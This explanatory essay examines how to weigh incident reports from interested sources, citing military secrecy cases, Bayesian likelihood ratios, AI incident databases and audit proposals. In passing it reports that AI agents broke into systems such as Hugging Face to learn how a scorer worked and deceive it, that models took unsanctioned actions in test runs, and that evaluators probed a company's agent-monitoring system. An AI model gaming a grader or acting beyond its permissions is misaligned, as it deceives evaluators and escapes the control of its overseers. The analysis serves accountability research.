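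A US official gave Cohen a different reason for the delay, saying that Central Command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The accounts of the old database make this plausible. But the Pentagon didn't need a complete explanation to say whose missile had hit the school. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month, though that case was simpler because it did not involve years of errors by several agencies. Pressure also came from within the governing party, where Republican senator Mike Rounds said that Congress had not received enough information.

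According to Cohen's sources, the military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week and concluded that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the available imagery and intelligence, but the sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July.

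The sources suspected that the third-stage review was skipped as damage control. A year earlier, the same kind of review had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. That assessment leaked, and the agency's director later lost his job. Skipping the review meant there would be no assessment to leak, much as a seller who avoids testing a product has no bad results to disclose. The US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could have.

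Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from interviews. Restricting access can protect witnesses and keep their accounts independent, but it may also have kept lessons about a fatal error from commanders who were still choosing targets.

### What American law allows officials to classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, has governed classification under every president since. An authorized official may classify information that the government owns or controls only if it belongs to one of eight categories, such as military operations, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, or the weaknesses of important systems. The official must also be able to describe the damage to national security that releasing the information could reasonably be expected to cause.

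Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information, or to keep it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment. The ban concerns the official's purpose, so a report on a mistaken strike can still be classified for another reason. For example, a page that describes the error may meet the test for classification because it also reveals what a spy satellite can see. If the official cites that reason, an outsider has no easy way to show that the real one was to prevent embarrassment.

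Enforcement is mostly internal. People with clearance who think a classification is improper can challenge it, and the order prohibits retaliation against them for doing so. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document for release, or sue under the Freedom of Information Act, but judges generally give great weight to officials' statements about national security. The order itself creates no right that a citizen can enforce in court.

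There are sound reasons to keep parts of the Minab report secret. The war was still going on in November, and Iran was attacking American forces. The dates of the images could show how often American satellites photograph a site. A full account of the target database might reveal which places the United States knew about, and details of the missile's route could help Iran's air defences. Soldiers who gave candid interviews might say less next time if their statements became public.

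None of these reasons obviously covers the whole report. The order requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, so they could release the rest. It is hard to see what Iran could learn from an admission that the United States fired the missile, or from a statement about whether commanders overrode warnings. The senators requested a version of the report with roughly this information.

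The Pentagon's public explanation for not releasing the report has been that the investigation is not finished, so it hasn't needed to defend a decision to classify it. An agency can withhold an unfinished report without classifying it, and section 1.7 doesn't cover that. However, there is evidence of wider secrecy in the war. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon and Central Command had used classification powers normally reserved for highly sensitive matters to restrict even basic information that the armed services used to share.

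### The crash report in United States v. Reynolds

An earlier American case shows what can happen when a court accepts a claim of secrecy without looking at the document. On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the thirteen people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

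The Air Force refused, telling the court that the plane had been on a highly secret mission and that releasing the documents would harm national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge ordered it to let him read the report in private so he could decide what the widows were entitled to see. When the government also refused to do that, he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000.

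In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. It said judges must not leave control over the evidence entirely to officials, but should not insist on reading a document, even alone in chambers, if the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. The Court saw such a danger here because the plane had been testing secret equipment at a time of international tension. It also noted that the government had offered to let the widows question the surviving crew. The widows settled for $170,000. *United States v. Reynolds* became the basis for the modern state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court.

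The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it online in 2000. It revealed very little about the secret equipment, but it recorded that the Air Force had failed to make a required change to the exhaust system to prevent engine fires, and that the plane had not been safe to fly. These findings would have been strong evidence for the widows in 1950.

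The families went back to court, accusing the government of having deceived the judges, and lost. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), a federal appeals court set a demanding standard that required the families to show deliberate fraud by an officer of the court, such as a government lawyer. It found that the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as truthful. The Air Force could have meant that the report would reveal how the B-29 worked and what was wrong with it, even if it said little about the test equipment. The B-29 was still in military use in 1950, so the concern was not absurd. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2006.

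*Herring* therefore doesn't show that the Air Force had a good reason to withhold every page, and *Reynolds* doesn't show that it lied. An official can sincerely believe that a document is sensitive even when it contains proof of negligence. The Air Force might have separated the sensitive material from the evidence of negligence by giving the report to the judge or an edited copy to the widows. Instead, the families waited about half a century to learn what the investigators had written.

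### What an outsider can infer from classification

Classification by itself is weak evidence of a cover-up, because armed forces classify so much. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a military classifies 95% of its damning reports on wartime strikes and 90% of its harmless ones. If an outsider thinks a report is equally likely to be damning or harmless, learning that it is classified should raise the estimated chance that it is damning from 50% to only about 51%. The inference stays weak whenever officials classify both kinds of report at similar rates.

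When officials release some secrets and keep others, outsiders can use what was released to judge the reasons for withholding the rest. In April the White House announced that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including 1,500 air-defence targets, and said that all were legitimate, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A government that published those figures during the war can't easily argue that operational security prevents it from saying anything about one strike on the first day. Official accounts of the Patriot's performance in the 2003 war were similarly selective.

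For Minab, this selective release and the skipped intelligence review are reasons to suspect that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment, but they are almost no evidence of whether AI contributed to the strike. Hegseth would have reason to delay a report that blamed Maven, since he had staked his strategy on AI, and equal reason to delay one that blamed his commanders or his cuts. Even a report that cleared the software would presumably have to admit that an American missile hit the school.

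## What the cases share and how to weigh a report from an interested source

The Pentagon's unreleased report on Minab is an extreme case, but most of the other failures also became public in a way the responsible organisation had not chosen. The table compares twelve cases. "Cost" means the cost to whoever made the matter public, whether a company, a leaker or a plaintiff.

| Case | Who found the failure | Who made it public | Delay | Cost to that source | Who checked the account |
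|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 1 day after OpenAI traced it | Legal exposure for OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research, on the agents' conduct only |
| Anthropic's test break-ins | Anthropic | Anthropic | 1 week | Legal exposure, lost trust | METR, with nothing published yet |
| Meta's test break-in | Irregular | Unnamed people, through the press | About 1 week | Unknown | No known outside review |
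| Google's test break-ins | Irregular | The press | 7 weeks | Unknown | No known outside review |
| Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unknown | Lost sales, offset by publicity | UK AI Security Institute, Mozilla |
| DeepMind's ChatGPT paper | DeepMind researchers | Unnamed scientists, through the press | Unknown | Risk to their jobs | Nobody, and DeepMind's side disputes it |
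| NIST's 2024 exercise | Participants | People who spoke to Wired | About 10 months | Risk to any serving staff | A participant, on the report's existence only |
| Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian | Cruise staff | A politician, through Forbes | 4 days | Little | Cruise's law firm, prosecutors |
| Tesla's missing crash data | The plaintiffs' specialist | The plaintiffs | 6 years after the crash | None, since it helped their claim | A court, with an appeal pending |
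| Patriot's success rate in 1991 | Congress's investigators, Postol | The same people | About 1 year | Little | Six physicists, on Postol's work |
| Anduril's drone boats | Navy sailors | The press, from a written warning | 6 months | Risk to whoever leaked it | No known outside review |
| American responsibility at Minab | Military investigators | Unnamed officials, through Reuters | 5 days, with official findings still unpublished | Risk to their jobs | Journalists and open-source groups |

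### What recurs

Most of these disclosures followed outside pressure. Only Anthropic announced a failure of its own without a known threat of exposure, and it had begun looking because of OpenAI's announcement. But the table can't show what share of failures organisations disclose voluntarily, because successfully hidden failures can't appear in it and small ones that a company volunteers in a system card rarely make news.

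Early accounts also tended to change. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later added four platforms to its list of those where its agents had compromised credentials. Anthropic wrote in July that its earliest incident dated from April, and in September it reported one from January. The Army cut its estimate of the Patriot's success rate from 96% to 59%. Most corrections made the organisation look worse, perhaps because it had first preferred a kind explanation, or because it had counted before its search was finished. An outsider can usually treat the first figure for damage as a minimum, unless the source gains from alarm. Anthropic's correction to its 2025 espionage report, for example, made the attack sound less dramatic.

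Explanations of why an AI system did something are less reliable than reports of what it did. Many news stories said that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could deceive it. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated the evidence for what happened and the evidence for why separately across 16 groups of incidents. For 13 groups, they had high confidence that an AI agent had acted, but they had high confidence in the cause for only one, an academic experiment on pricing.

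Someone else usually decided what the outside reviewers could examine. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions for its reviewers, Cruise's law firm did not interview the regulators, and the Pentagon declined to compare its secret Patriot data with the physicists' footage. A clean result from such a review covers only what the reviewer could see.

### How companies, contractors and armed forces differ

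The delays seem to depend more on who else had the evidence than on the type of organisation. Hugging Face had its own logs, and Irregular knew about all its clients' incidents, so those cases came out within weeks. Nobody outside Tesla had the crash recording until a specialist recovered the data from the wrecked car.

The organisations fear different things. An AI company can lose customers, face lawsuits and have to admit problems in a prospectus. A weapon maker depends on a few large buyers whose officials may want the weapon to succeed, and the law largely shields the maker from product liability. Bad news about weapons therefore tends to come from the people who use them, such as the sailors who wrote about Anduril's boats.

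The military can classify evidence and may be able to keep it out of court for decades, as the B-29 widows found. But the military answers to legislators and auditors who can demand records, and they corrected the Army's claims about the Patriot within about a year. No comparable body has publicly examined the break-ins by Google's models.

### How probable the report was anyway

A rough calculation can take these differences in motive into account. Suppose someone hears of a new failure and wants to know whether it was serious. "Serious" needs a definite meaning, such as real harm to people outside the company. Before reading the source's report, they put the chance that the failure was serious at 20%.

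The next step is to estimate how probable the report would be if the failure was serious, and how probable it would be if it was not. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The table compares a source that wants publicity with one that harms itself by admitting a failure, for example by exposing itself to a lawsuit. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

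| Source | Chance of an alarming report if serious | Chance of one if not serious | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks publicity | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Pays for the admission | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% | 15% |

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 failures are serious. The publicity-seeker raises the alarm about 180 of the serious ones and 480 of the others, so 27% of its 660 alarms are about serious failures. The source that loses by admitting failures admits 60 serious ones and 16 others, so 79% of its 76 admissions are about serious failures.

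Silence, by contrast, is more informative when it comes from a source that loves publicity. If such a source says nothing, the failure was probably minor, and the estimated chance that it was serious falls from 20% to 6%. If the source stood to lose by speaking, the estimate falls only to 15%, because such a source usually keeps quiet even about serious failures. These figures assume that outsiders know the source had something to report. If they are unsure, as in Dye's model, they can infer less from its silence.

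The result depends heavily on the 0.02. If the second source would make the same admission in 10% of minor cases, the ratio drops from 15 to 3, and the estimate rises only to 43%. The ratio is close to 1 for the warnings of catastrophe in Anthropic's prospectus, because its lawyers had reason to include them either way.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of updating for estimates of AI risk when new tests and incidents come in. It also notes that well-calibrated probabilities are hard to get from experts. An outsider guessing at a company's motives will do no better, so the comparison between two sources deserves more trust than the final percentage. Trying several values can show whether the conclusion still holds.

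The guesses can be less arbitrary if we know how often the source's earlier warnings were about something minor, how many people could contradict it, and what penalty it would face for a false statement.

Reports count as separate evidence only if they have separate origins. An admission with a likelihood ratio of 15 would raise a 20% estimate to 79%. A second, independent admission with the same ratio would raise it to 98%, but one that repeats the first should leave it at 79%. News stories about Minab that relied on the same few officials are closer to one report than to several. The similar judgements that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic reached about Anthropic's models had separate origins.

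### When one report contains several claims

An institution may admit something that harms it and assert something that helps it on the same page, so each claim needs its own likelihood ratio.

In its September assessment of its break-ins, for example, Anthropic judged that its models had been reckless. That was largely a statement against interest, so it has a high likelihood ratio. Anthropic also reported that a wider search had found no other comparable incident, which was reassuring, but a company that had searched badly might have reported the same thing. Suppose Anthropic would give this assurance with probability 0.9 if there were no other incidents to find and 0.7 if there were. A reader who was 50% confident that there were none should then move only to 56%. The figures showing that newer models behaved better also helped Anthropic, and their value depends on how well its tests imitated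 the real incidents.

Candour about one claim counts a little in favour of a report's other claims, because it suggests that the authors are not just writing advertising. But a press officer could include a small embarrassing admission to create that impression, so the credit should be small, and smaller still if the admission was about to come out anyway.

When a claim both alarms regulators and attracts customers, as Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview did, outsiders may disagree about where the company's overall interest lies. They should then use a ratio near 1 and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word, such as Mozilla's repairs.

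### Whether this is merely ad hominem

Philosophers call it an ad hominem fallacy to reject a claim because of who makes it. Someone could object that the method is the same fallacy carried out with arithmetic, and that we should judge a report only by its evidence.

The objection is right about evidence that outsiders can examine. Postol's opposition to missile-defence plans did not affect how far a Scud moved between two frames of public television footage. But much of what companies and armies report is testimony, because they keep the transcripts, logs and test records to themselves. A reader who can't inspect the evidence has to decide how far to trust the witness. Courts face the same problem, so they let lawyers question witnesses about their interests.

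A cynic who says "they would say that anyway" is claiming that the report was equally probable whether or not the failure was serious. That is a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the estimate at 20% rather than lowering it to zero. An alarming report would be evidence against a serious failure only if the source were more likely to make it when the failure was minor, which is rarely plausible. People who saw Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview as marketing had a reason to ignore it, but not to conclude that the model was harmless.

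Motives are hard to weigh because anyone can invent one. One reader may see an admission as honesty and another as a plan to win favourable laws, and each can choose numbers to match. It helps to choose the numbers before reading the report and to judge critics the same way. Altman had a commercial reason to call Anthropic's warning marketing, just as Anthropic had one to issue it.

### Why published incidents are not failure rates

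The likelihood ratio applies to one report at a time. A reader who instead counts incidents in a large database still has to judge motives, because interested people also influence what gets into the databases.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this effect. It uses 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings that 328 companies made to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. These companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Language models sorted the incidents and the risk warnings into 24 types, and a human coder who checked samples largely agreed with the results.

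For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In half of them, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

Companies' filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The matched incidents included fewer than five system failures for each of these social harms, but among incidents whose risk type the companies had disclosed, the ratio was about 130 to 1. Someone who relied on the filings would therefore think that AI hardly ever causes such social harms.

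Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms in their filings when those harms could cost them money. They observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost, so they can't rule out that some companies concealed expensive harms. A matching warning doesn't show much candour either, since a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counts as disclosure of any incident of that type. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become more open, or their lawyers may have added standard paragraphs about AI. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed.

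The study also leaves out privately held companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The databases depend on news coverage, so even the full set of 9,001 incidents includes only those that somebody reported.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) show how the route to publication can create a pattern that looks like a fact about AI. They searched 17 kinds of source for failures of AI agents and found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records after they merged duplicates. One person labelled the records and another checked the labels. Each record shows whether a real party suffered harm or somebody only demonstrated that harm was possible.

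In 336 records, an agent based on generative AI had taken the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. The share rose with the agent's independence, from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. This rise may partly reflect how the cases became public, so it doesn't by itself show that autonomy makes an agent almost seven times as dangerous. The table below divides the same records by how the public learned of them. "Field events" are attacks and accidents in actual use, while the last column covers reported security flaws and demonstrations by researchers.

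| Type of agent | All records with real harm | Share of records that are field events | Harm in field events | Harm in reported flaws and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval to act | 2 of 25 (8%) | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

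For every type of agent, nearly all field events involved harm and almost none of the other records did. The steep rise in harm from assistants to fully autonomous systems comes mainly from the mix of records. Researchers had reported many flaws in assistants before they harmed anyone, while most records of fully autonomous systems began with something going wrong.

This doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless. An accident without harm is less likely to become news, so the type of record is closely tied to the outcome, and some of the groups are very small. The registry also doesn't show how many agents ran without trouble, and a single prolific source can change its figures. When Kumar and colleagues left out the largest source, one security researcher's website, the overall share with real harm rose from 24% to 31%.

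They disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, so it would benefit if readers took the 54% as a measure of how dangerous autonomous agents are. They warn against that reading even though the warning goes against their employer's interest, which makes it more believable than the figure alone would have been.

### What would make reports easier to trust

If companies published how many tests they had run, outsiders could judge how common failures are. The UK AI Security Institute published its run counts for its July accident. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. Readers can use these counts to compare the two models' rates, which they couldn't do with only a list of incidents.

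But counts can mislead, because a company that looks harder for failures will find more of them, and a company with a poor record could run thousands of easy tests to lower its failure rate. Companies would also need a common definition of a test run, and a detailed list could show rivals what they were working on. Even governments don't always keep a public list of who is testing what. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that the announcement later disappeared from its website.

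**Raw records.** Transcripts and logs let outsiders challenge a company's explanation, just as Anthropic's own reruns cast doubt on its first account. But publishing them can expose victims, trade secrets and methods of attack, and the volume can be enormous, as it was in Anthropic's wider search. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. A regulator or reviewer might get the full record while the public gets a summary, though the public then has to trust the reviewer. A company could at least publish cryptographic hashes of its logs soon after an incident, as Anthropic did for some of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found.

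A fixed deadline stops a company from waiting for a quiet news day, and makes a late report suspicious. But deadlines also cause more mistakes, because staff have to write before they understand what happened. Anthropic published within a week and later withdrew much of its explanation. One solution is a short deadline for the basic facts and a longer one for the cause. The ten-day update requirement that American road-safety regulators dropped in 2025 would have served this purpose if Cruise had used it honestly.

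**Reviewers who control their own scope and text.** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one within a day.

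Under the proposal, evaluators would be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. They would report serious problems to a named senior employee and, if necessary, to the board. Continuous access would also reduce a selection effect, since a company that decides when to commission reviews may choose times when it expects a good result.

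Companies would have to supply staff time and let outsiders see valuable secrets. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may grow too friendly with them or hope for a job at the company. In banking, certain senior American examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, which partly addresses the problem. There are also few qualified evaluators. Charnock and colleagues discuss a clause that would let a company block publication of the findings. Such a clause could persuade more companies to take part but would defeat much of the purpose. They think the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks, but the evidence so far comes from two short assessments at companies that volunteered.

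An evaluator who fears a lawsuit may test less or soften the report. The proposal therefore includes a safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith work within agreed limits. It would also preserve evaluators' rights to report wrongdoing to the authorities. It is hard to define limits that don't excuse misconduct or scare people away from unexpected findings.

Companies have a similar fear. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, so a company may reasonably worry that inviting scrutiny will produce evidence against it. A voluntary system also exposes only the companies that take part. The law could limit the use of incident reports in lawsuits, but Allmendinger and colleagues instead want authorities to make social harms expensive for companies, for example through fines, so that companies have to tell investors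 about them. Higher penalties would make more harms financially important, but they would also give companies more reason to hide them.

Protection would also change what outsiders can infer from an admission. Suppose immunity led a company to report 80% of serious failures instead of 30%, and 30% of minor ones instead of 2%. An admission would then raise an outsider's estimate that a failure was serious from 20% to only 40%, instead of 79%, because admitting a failure would no longer do the company much harm. But silence would lower the estimate to 7% instead of 15%, and the public would hear about far more of the serious failures.

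Injured people could lose the most, since they may need a company's own account to prove their case. Lawmakers could protect only the written report and leave the underlying logs and recordings available to a court, which would preserve evidence like the data in the Tesla case. They would have to draft the rule carefully, because a company would then have a reason to put its most damaging analysis only in the protected report.
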